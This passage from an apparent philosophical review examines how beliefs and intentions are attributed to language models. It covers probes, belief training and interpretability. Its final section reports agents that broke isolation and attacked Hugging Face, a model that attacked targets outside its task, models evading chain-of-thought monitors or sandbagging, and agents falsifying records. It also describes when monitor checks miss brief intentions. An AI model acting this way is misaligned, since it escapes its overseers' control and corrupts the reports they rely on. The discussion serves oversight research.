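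The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Beliefs about cities had the highest median score in 11 of the 12 models. Larger models were not consistently more resilient. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores much closer to 1. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing beliefs than as absolute measures, and a score of 0.88 does not mean that a belief would survive 88 per cent of real conversations.

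A high score also does not show that a belief is open to evidence. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that no evidence could change would be very stable. Most of the statements in X have nothing to do with P. The location of Surat has no bearing on the location of Lima, so almost nothing a rational agent learns about one should change its belief about the other. When a belief fails this test, irrelevant text has probably interfered with it.

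They then tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different scores, and asked the model whether each statement was true or false. Three challenges followed, such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" These express doubt but give no reason for it. After each message, the researchers recorded the probability u that the model assigned to its original answer, and measured how much it had moved on average:

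M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|)/3.

Suppose the probability goes from 95 to 80 to 85 to 60 per cent. The changes are 15, 5 and 25 points, so M is 15 points, even though the model never changes its answer. Because a rise counts as much as a fall, M measures how unsettled an answer is, not whether the model yielded.

The less resilient belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. If the measure were useless, 30 or more would occur less than once in 20,000 experiments, but this assumes that the combinations are independent, and they are not, because the models judged the same statements. The differences were also small, typically between one and three percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24.

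This experiment controls for chance better than the debates do. The researchers recorded probabilities directly and gave both beliefs in a pair the same challenges in the same order, so neither random sampling nor the effect of repeating a question can explain the difference. The result therefore gives some support to the distinction between confidence and resilience that the stability view relies on. A belief's resilience helps a little to predict what a model will do under pressure, even if we already know how confident the model is.

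### Beliefs instilled by training

To implant false beliefs in models, Slocum and colleagues trained them on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact. Training can also instil a belief that the training material hardly ever states.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its prediction on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a few core beliefs about ourselves shape how we react, what we notice, how we explain events and whether we try. Someone who believes she is incapable might react to a late bus by assuming she misread the timetable, and might later decide not to apply for a job. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained only on reactions like the one to the bus would also acquire the underlying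 belief and its other effects.

They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday situations, making a separate version of each model for each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They then tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. They counted the reply to which a model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. The main analysis used only kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the person copes or why an event happened.

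Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 17 per cent of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time. However, the versions trained as unlovable moved more towards the replies for "worthless" than towards those for "unlovable". People also confused these two negative beliefs most often in the clinicians' review of the questionnaire.

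Random variation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers did not sample any text for the questionnaire, and they repeated the training of four models from different random starting points and got similar results. They also trained three models on emotionally neutral reactions to the same situations. In all three, for every belief and starting point, the version trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral version did.

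The training also changed the models' behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" one. The two versions gave similar numbers of correct answers when "I don't know" was not an option, so their knowledge was about equal. "Worthless" versions were also less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own. These results are useful to an interpretivist because attributing one belief to a model helps predict both its replies about late buses and its behaviour in a quiz. But the belief in being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and several other measures depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative.

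The trained belief remained when the researchers removed the instructions they had used in training or told the model that it was a helpful assistant, though the effect on the questionnaire fell to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size. However, when the researchers subtracted how probable each reply was without its particular situation, the effect in one model fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of what that model had learned may therefore have been a general preference for certain kinds of reply.

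Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or responses to contrary evidence, so we know that the belief can persist but not how resilient it is. The training also gave the models no good reason for the change, since reactions to a late bus are not evidence that a model is bad at geography.

### A change of mind or a change of agent

If Jay makes peace with Sally, he is the same person who used to avoid her. It is less clear whether a model that doubts its own answers after training is the same agent as before. If the agent is an exact set of weights, any training replaces it, even if the training only corrects a single date. This seems too strict, since learning also changes a person's brain. If the agent is a conversation, training cannot change its mind, because the new weights apply only to later conversations. So only something longer-lasting, such as a persona or a series of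 model versions, could have one opinion before training and another after it.

Training bypasses the model's own reasoning. We can judge from the cause of a change in belief whether the change was rational, but not whether the agent survived it. If a hypnotist convinced Jay that he couldn't cook, Jay would not have changed his mind for any reason he could defend, but he would still be Jay, and his friends would try to talk him out of it.

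How much else changed is a better guide. A model that acquires one false fact from synthetic documents, and otherwise answers as before, is most naturally described as the same agent with a new belief. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment changed more than that, but they kept most of their knowledge and still refused at least 94 per cent of harmful requests. They gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to at most 0.1 per cent of a set of open questions, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for models that other researchers had trained in a way known to cause broad misbehaviour. On a persona account, the models trained by the other researchers look more like a new character, while Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models look more like the same character with a low opinion of itself.

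Even this description may be too simple. Wu and colleagues also asked some of their models about other people, including one who never appeared in the training material, and the models' judgements of these people changed about as much as their judgements of themselves. A model that seems to have lost confidence in itself may therefore have come to expect everyone to be incapable.

The trained models also differ from people in a way that does not depend on how much changed. Wu and colleagues left the original weights as they were and stored each belief in a small set of additional weights that they could attach or remove, so the original, the "incapable" version and the "capable" version could all run at the same time. When Jay changes his mind, nobody is left who holds his old opinion for the same reasons, but here the original model is still available and answers as it did before. In this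 respect, the trained versions are more like twins who grew up in different homes than like one person before and after a change of mind. If a developer deleted the original and kept only the "incapable" version, it would be more natural to say that one agent had changed. Yet that version would be exactly the same in either case, so the question seems to be partly about how we choose to count agents.

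An instruction can reproduce much of the effect of training. When Wu and colleagues described the belief in the prompt instead, the most effective prompts shifted the questionnaire answers by 7 to 21 points, and the effects on behaviour reappeared in 14 of 16 tests. However, the trained belief partly survived a change of role, whereas a prompted belief disappears when the prompt is deleted, which suggests that the training may have done more than teach the models a role. We could learn more by showing an "incapable" model a record of its correct answers. If it then began to answer questions that it had previously avoided, it would be revising its view of its ability in response to evidence, as Jay might after cooking a few good dinners. If it agreed that the record was excellent but kept saying "I don't know", the training would have given it more of a habit than a belief.

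## Whether interpretability methods can follow attitudes that change

A model may deny at the start of a conversation that chakras affect anyone's health, then insist an hour later that they do. It may have come to treat the claim as true, or it may be going along with the user while still treating it as false. Its answers could be the same either way, so researchers look for the difference in its activations. However, a method that measures beliefs correctly at the start of a conversation may be measuring something else by the end, even if researchers apply it at every token so that they can detect changes with little delay.

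### How a probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. They then fit a formula that predicts from those numbers alone whether the statement is true. In logistic regression, a common choice, the formula gives a score

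s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the researchers choose the other numbers to fit the labels. The probability of "true" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50 per cent and a score of 2 means 88 per cent. We can picture the activations as a point in a space with n dimensions. The numbers w₁ to wₙ then define a direction in that space, and the score rises as the point moves in that direction.

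If a probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but this doesn't tell us what the information is. Suppose a model had only two activations, T and E. T is 1 if the model treats the answer it is processing as true and −1 if it doesn't, while E is 1 if the answer is the one expected in the conversation and −1 if it isn't. In ordinary conversations the true answer is the expected one, so T and E always agree, and a probe could rely on either without making mistakes. If the probe relied on E, a researcher who called its output a belief would not find out until T and E differed.

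### What would make a probe's output a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, which a representation can meet to different degrees. The first is accuracy, which requires the representation to be mostly correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in sentences without negation.

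Coherence requires a probe to give similar outputs for sentences that mean the same, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and sensible outputs for combinations of sentences. Coherence alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because a probe could also meet this condition by detecting what most Westerners believe, which is fairly consistent too.

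Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's activations to work on different topics. If a model stored truth along one line in activation space but reversed the direction for some topics, Herrmann and Levinstein would count the reversed direction as a different code. The same would presumably apply if the direction reversed partway through a conversation.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when producing text. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

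None of these four conditions sets a minimum duration, so a representation that lasts for a single reply could meet them all. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at different times should be related, though they suggest that some should perhaps survive most new information in a conversation, as Leitgeb requires.

### A running record of attitudes

A truth probe covers only beliefs, and only those about statements that someone thought to test. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the more ambitious goal of thought logging, which would keep a running record of a system's most important propositional attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program lists its goal of winning, its judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, its new goal of making that move, and then the move. If the opponent's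 reply reduced the program's confidence to 30 per cent, the log would show the change at once, without anyone having to infer it from later moves.

Chalmers wants the log to record attitudes because a list of active concepts would not distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Recording complete propositions isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may want one to happen. The log could not list every attitude, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. It could record only the attitudes active at the time, which in a neural network would be in the activations.

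Several methods do part of this job, but each has obstacles. Probes normally need a separate training run for each proposition, and researchers have to know the right answers in advance. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals. Feng and colleagues made probes more flexible by reading names and countries separately and then detecting which belong together, so their method can report, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Sparse autoencoders, the technique that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, don't require a list of concepts in advance, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. A chain of thought is already in sentences and may include goals as well as beliefs, but it often omits or misstates what influenced the answer.

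Researchers can also locate a fact in a model by editing it. After they changed one model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. The edit had some of the effects of a change in belief, though fewer than we would expect in a person.

A theoretical problem underlies these practical ones. Nobody has a complete account of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Some theories appeal to the state's normal causes, and others to its effects. Probes depend mainly on evidence about causes, and editing on evidence about effects. Chalmers thinks a full account will probably need both.

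Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief, much like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. A thought log could record each judgement, but this would help only if "believes p" meant the same thing in entries made an hour apart.

### Conversations that reverse a probe

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* tests whether a truth probe keeps working as a conversation develops. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied the largest of the Gemma 3 models, which has 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and about the subject of each conversation. They gave the model every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations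 as it processed the answer. A probe trained on the general questions then scored how factual each answer was. To summarise the scores, they added up the difference between the two answers to each question:

margin = Σ [s(question, factual answer) − s(question, other answer)].

The question adds 5 to the margin if the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, and subtracts 5 if the scores are reversed. Raising or lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin.

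The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse all its answers, then showed it two examples, including one in which the Earth was a million times larger than the sun. The margin became negative, so false answers scored higher than true ones. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. These probes had apparently relied on something like E in the two-number example. For their main experiments, the researchers therefore trained the probe on both opposite-day and ordinary questions, so that it had to find a direction that separated the facts from the instruction to contradict them.

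They then replayed two existing conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed too. The table shows the percentage that were factual by the researchers' standard.

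| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

On consciousness, the researchers counted denials that the model has experiences as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation doesn't have this problem, and the model gave no factual answers in it.

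Lampinen and colleagues found a similar reversal when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation instead of replaying a script written by someone else. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and after a few turns the representations swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review what it had said. The model criticised its earlier answers, and the margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive.

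Stories changed the model's representations of the relevant questions much less than the conversations did. The representations hardly changed after the model had apparently written a tale about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model with its own name that became conscious.

The effect was weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, and there was little change in one with 4 billion. Another model, Qwen3 14B, also reversed on opposite day. The researchers could not use it in the consciousness test because it answered those questions at about chance level to begin with. They tried few conversations, so we don't know how often ordinary ones produce a reversal.

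### Three readings of the reversal

On one reading, the model's belief changed. Its answers and activations changed together, mostly on the topic of the conversation, and the improved probe was not simply detecting an instruction to say the opposite. Someone who thinks attitudes can be brief could say that Gemma believed in chakras for the rest of the conversation.

The two-sided argument is a problem for this reading. The representations changed whenever the other copy spoke, but it seems unlikely that each message contained good enough evidence to overturn the one before. A rational believer would almost never reverse its opinion so many times, and an irrational one would be unlikely to do so exactly when the speaker changed.

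The researchers prefer the explanation that the model's role changed. On this reading, the model represents what is true according to the character it is playing, so its activations follow the speakers in the argument and partly recover when it takes on the role of critic. Opposite day does not rule this out, because someone who gives reversed answers as a game still knows the facts. The two-number example could include a third activation, C, for what the current character takes to be true. C would agree with T both in ordinary conversations and on opposite day, so the improved probe could have relied on C without the researchers noticing.

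Some results cited in favour of the role reading are closer to neutral. A model computes the same activations from the same text whoever wrote it, so replayed scripts should have similar effects whether the text changes the model's beliefs or its role. The weak effect of stories also fits both readings, because a story neither gives the model the role of someone who accepts its claims nor provides good evidence for them.

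The meaning of the direction may also have changed, in which case neither the belief nor the role explains the reversal. A steering experiment shows that something like this can happen. The researchers found a direction in the activations just before an answer, and pushing the activations along it made the model more inclined to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more inclined to answer no to questions about chakras. For consciousness, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

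This was a different direction from the one in the main experiments, and the researchers measured it at a different point in the text. The result therefore shows that a direction's effect can change, but not that the factuality direction's effect did. A change in the factuality direction's meaning would probably also have affected general facts, yet the same probe still classified those correctly. And if only the direction's meaning had changed, the model should have kept giving its old answers, but it didn't. A change of meaning could have distorted the scores, but something else must have changed as well.

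So the evidence favours a change of role in the two-sided argument. It is less decisive for the chakras conversation, where the model moved steadily in one direction. The researchers also measured the factuality direction only after each answer was in the text, so they could not test whether the direction helped to produce the answers, which Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

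Researchers should first check whether a probe's direction still means the same thing at the end of a conversation. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers tested this with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. They told the models to adopt one extreme or the other of each state, and checked whether the probes could still distinguish the extremes in turns two through ten. The probes could do so in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. The gap between the extremes of interest shrank from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, so that probe became less sensitive but did not reverse.

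Lampinen and colleagues' general questions serve a similar purpose, but they can't show whether the direction reversed for one subject only. Researchers could test this by adding facts about that subject that the conversation gave the model no reason to deny, such as that the word "chakra" comes from Sanskrit. If the probe classified these correctly but reversed on whether chakras heal people, the reversal would be unlikely to come from a change in how the model encodes truth for the whole subject.

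Researchers could also test whether the original answer is still present in the activations. They could lead a model to deny a different familiar fact in each of fifty conversations, train a new probe on activations from the end of forty of them, and test it on the other ten. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a broadly similar result. Many earlier probes missed falsehoods that models told while playing 15 characters who contradict established facts, and every earlier probe failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. But a new probe separated true from false statements even during role-play, so the information was still in the activations, at least for characters as explicit as these.

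That still doesn't show what the models believed. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's default belief, even if it fits the character. This assumes that the assistant still holds its default belief while playing the character. But a model might keep its original answer as information about what most people think and no longer rely on it, just as someone who has left a religion can still say what it teaches.

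*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses historical characters to look for the difference between playing a role and having realised it. It compares false claims that people of the period believed with false claims they did not. If a model playing a medieval astronomer represented only the first kind as true, its activations would be tracking the astronomer's views, not just representing false claims in general as more likely to be true. However, a direction in the activations that tracked the current character's beliefs would give the same result even if the model was only playing the role.

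Researchers would have to vary the evidence and the character independently to tell a change of belief from a change of role. They could make two copies of the model after the chakras conversation. In one, the model would stay in character but read a careful study that found no effect on health. In the other, it would learn nothing new about chakras, but the user would ask it to drop the character and help with something else. If the model had changed its belief, the study should have more effect than the request. If it had changed only its role, the request should restore its original answers, and the study should have little effect unless the character was someone who respects studies. Lampinen and colleagues' extra exchange can't distinguish these cases because it both changed the role and prompted the model to give reasons.

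### The case for starting with behaviour

The experiment with two copies would need to examine the model's behavior as well as its activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on models' attitudes should start with behavior. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: no one would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone, but someone who had watched birds fly would know what to look for in a feather.

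Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A barrister may take her client's innocence for granted throughout a trial without believing it. Both states can guide what she says, cover many subjects and fit together logically, so both could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require. We can tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If Gemma praised chakras in a poem but would not tell a diabetic user to replace her insulin with chakra exercises, its attitude would look more like acceptance than belief. Current probes are too crude to show this because researchers train them on labels for truth, not on the difference between belief and acceptance.

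Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention when they discuss a paper by Williams, which compares some representations in language models with intentions. These representations can be abstract and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. But when a model had settled on a word to end a rhyming couplet, another suitable word still influenced how it completed the line, so Williams doubts that the model was really committed to the word it had chosen. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave a good alternative open. We could better tell whether the model was committed by changing its situation and seeing when it switched.

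They recommend varying a model's instructions, tools, conversation history and training, and using tests that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. They accept that the results may not carry over to new settings. They cite Geng and colleagues' experiments as a success for this approach, although those experiments did not show that stated beliefs and actions changed together on the same questions.

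Behavioural evidence also has a more general limit, because a given pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of aims and mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for preferences. Friedman and Duede don't reject interpretability, and combining it with behavioural evidence would help. If a model's advice changed with the stakes but its representation of the facts stayed the same, we would have some reason to say that its belief was stable and only what it was willing to accept had changed.

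*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tracks a model's answers without letting the questions disturb the conversation. Its researchers had a model secretly choose one of a set of numbered targets, as in twenty questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy for the number, while the original continued undisturbed. The drift rate is the number of times that the target changed, divided by the number of turns. The researchers also measured how much the probabilities moved from one turn to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

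D = Σ Pₜ(i) log[Pₜ(i)/Pₜ₋₁(i)],

where Pₜ(i) is the probability of target i at turn t. The two measures can differ a great deal. If the probabilities of two targets go from 90 and 10 per cent to 10 and 90, the drift rate counts one change, just as it does if they go from 55 and 45 to 45 and 55. The divergence is about 88 times as large in the first case.

*Not One Belief* (2026) compares a probe's output with the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer within the same conversations. The researchers use the same probe at every turn and do not treat its output as a measure of truth. They examine which of these quantities change after each kind of user message, such as a request to answer again or a statement that the model was right.

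### Reading what a model is ready to say

A newer method reads activations without training a separate probe for each proposition. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer at that token and every later one, and average the results over a thousand texts:

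J = average of ∂h(final layer, later token)/∂h(this layer, this token).

Multiplying a set of activations by J and applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers can do this for every token, which produces something like a primitive thought log. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, words such as "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists as it counted, though it never wrote them. The researchers compare these representations to the contents of a shared workspace in the brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

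Some of the words the lens shows would help to distinguish belief from role-playing. The lens showed "fictional" when Claude played a different character, and similar words when Claude seemed to have recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations in the test, Claude sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. This result satisfies at least part of the condition of use, and it shows what a study of behaviour alone could miss. If the lens showed "fictional" throughout the chakras conversation, we would have better evidence that the model was playing a role. If the word appeared at first and then faded while the model went on praising chakras, the role might have turned into something closer to belief.

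A list of words is not enough to identify a model's attitudes, since "fictional" could refer to the character, the user's story or the chakras themselves. The basic method also covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues found its readings mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word.

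Like a probe that is trained only once, the lens may become inaccurate as a conversation proceeds. J is averaged over many texts to capture what activations usually do, but in the steering experiment on Gemma, the same push had opposite effects before and after one conversation. Researchers could check for this by recalculating the effect within the conversation. The label "fictional", for example, would be out of date if the activations it was applied to no longer made the model more likely to use that word when asked what it was doing.

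## What people who oversee AI systems can rest on such attributions

Developers, monitors, investigators and users may all say that a model "intends" something, but the intention has to last much longer for some of their purposes than for others. A developer about to release a model wants to know how it will behave over the coming months, while someone monitoring it wants to know what it is about to do. An investigator wants to know why it did something last week, and a user wants to know whether it will keep following an instruction.

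### Judging a model before release

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 tasks, each with permission to use some files and accounts but not others. The model never uses anything it shouldn't, and the developer reports that the model "intends to stay within its permissions". None of the intentions in the test will still exist after release, because each belonged to a conversation that has ended. But the model's tendency to form such an intention in every new conversation has to last for as long as people use the model.

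The test is decent evidence of this tendency for tasks of the same kind. If the model broke its permissions in 1 per cent of such tasks, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once during the test. But a rate of 0.2 per cent, which would mean 2,000 violations in a million tasks, could easily have gone unnoticed. The test is much weaker evidence about conditions it did not include. After any of the following changes, the developer would need to test again before relying on the finding.

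| Kind of change | What happens | Why the finding may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The instructions describe the permissions less clearly than the test did | The model may treat anything they don't forbid as allowed |
| Context | The task turns out to be impossible within the permissions | The model never had to choose between the task and the limits |
| Context | Other agents ask for help or are already breaking the rules | The model worked alone in the test |
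| Context | The conversation grows very long, or the software replaces its beginning with a summary | Accumulated text can change what a model does, and the summary may leave out the permissions |
| Context | Nothing suggests that the task is a test | The model may have behaved well because it recognised one |
| Persona | A user draws the model into a different character | The new character may have other aims |
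| Training | The developer trains the model further, or replaces it under the same name | The tendency depended on the old weights |
| Training | The product hands the conversation to another model | The developer tested only the first model |

A move to another server would not matter, and neither would a new conversation of the kind that the developer tested.

Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much context can matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The result was less favourable in simulated cybersecurity work run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests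 AI models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack on outside targets that its task did not cover, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The behaviour became much less common when the institute told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

Both results can be correct, because Astra may respect limits more than Sol does in ordinary coding but less in loosely worded cybersecurity tasks. The developer in the example should therefore make the attribution conditional, for instance by saying that the model stays within its permissions when the instructions list them in full and the task is possible.

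Other agents can also change a model's context. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity exercises. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had exercises that happened to be impossible. Once the attack had begun, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the main message board quickly joined in.

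Testing each agent alone, on a task it could complete, would have missed both of these influences. Such a test would also have relied on the agents being independent of one another. If one agent in a thousand breaks the rules and then persuades the rest to join it, the behaviour of a typical agent on its own is a poor guide to what ten thousand will do together.

### Watching a model while it runs

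Overseers can rely on a monitor's attribution of a current intention to a model only if that intention lasts, or changes in a way the monitor can predict, until someone can respond. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI checks the agents doing some of its internal work at the end of each turn and is moving towards checking them at least every 30 minutes.

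An agent can form an intention and carry it out between two checks. If it decides to copy a password and finishes five minutes later, a monitor that examines only its current state every 30 minutes has a one in six chance of checking during those five minutes. A monitor that reads everything since the last check won't miss the episode because of timing, but may detect it up to 25 minutes after the agent has finished. For intentions this brief, overseers do better to watch for circumstances that tend to produce them, such as an impossible task or an exposed password, and to have software block the action.

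If a model writes a chain of thought before it acts, a monitor has earlier evidence. When the model has to work out a complicated plan in writing, the monitor can read the plan, often before the model has done any harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading chains of thought for "the intent to misbehave", but warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

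### How far written reasoning reveals an intention

This evidence is only as good as the connection between what a model writes and what it goes on to do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported, as a reassuring finding, that models could seldom change their reasoning on request. Six months later, Astra could do so much more often. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

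Astra is also less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings included no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A monitor therefore still has a fair chance of reading a long and difficult plan, but may never see a short one in writing.

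These results matter most for interpreting a clean record. Suppose that a model intends to break the rules in 2 per cent of its runs and reveals this in writing in 80 per cent of those runs. Suppose also that the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of runs without that intention. If the monitor finds nothing in a run, the chance that the model intended to break the rules falls from 2 to 0.4 per cent. If the model reveals the intention only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 1.6 per cent. An incriminating passage would be worth investigating in either case.

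None of this shows that Astra usually wants to deceive anyone. OpenAI got its evasion results mostly by telling the model to evade, and the same overview reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Inc. Russia reports that in a later OpenAI study, some models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping monitors.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The paper describes both measures as imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they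 become more capable.

Training can also spoil the evidence if it rewards models for reasoning that looks good. OpenAI once accidentally trained models this way and concluded that doing so had probably not made their reasoning much less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have justified.

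The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. This helped all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, such as training that penalised what a monitor could detect. However, a monitor may be able to predict an answer from the reasoning without learning the motive. If the model in the wine example wrote "I'll tell him that wine is good for the heart", a monitor would know what the model was about to say, but not whether it believed this or wanted to please the vineyard owner.

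### Explaining an incident afterwards

An investigator only needs to show that an agent had an attitude when it acted. As with the recording of Jay at 7.41, the best evidence is an independent record made at the time. To investigate the attack on Hugging Face, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their original reasoning. It concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the automated scorer for their exercises worked, not to steal answers.

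Some of the evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. METR had an AI system label every motive each agent had expressed. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The agents averaged 3.7 motives across all seven labels. We therefore can't tell from the labels which motive led an agent to join, just as we can't tell which of two reasons took Alice to her office if we know only that she had both. When the AI system had to pick a main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer about 60 per cent of the time and solutions or records about 30 per cent, but METR thinks the two were often hard to separate.

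How well the agents' beliefs fit their actions is better evidence. They soon worked out how to produce passing answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had included no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers. Their false belief explains why they went to such lengths to get information they did not need, which is hard to explain from their actual situation alone. Many were also confident that their exercises were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

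One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, as we would expect if it wanted access only as a means to something else. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

METR cautions that nobody checked the labels carefully and that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every case it found was a small and obvious experiment. An AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on it. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading.

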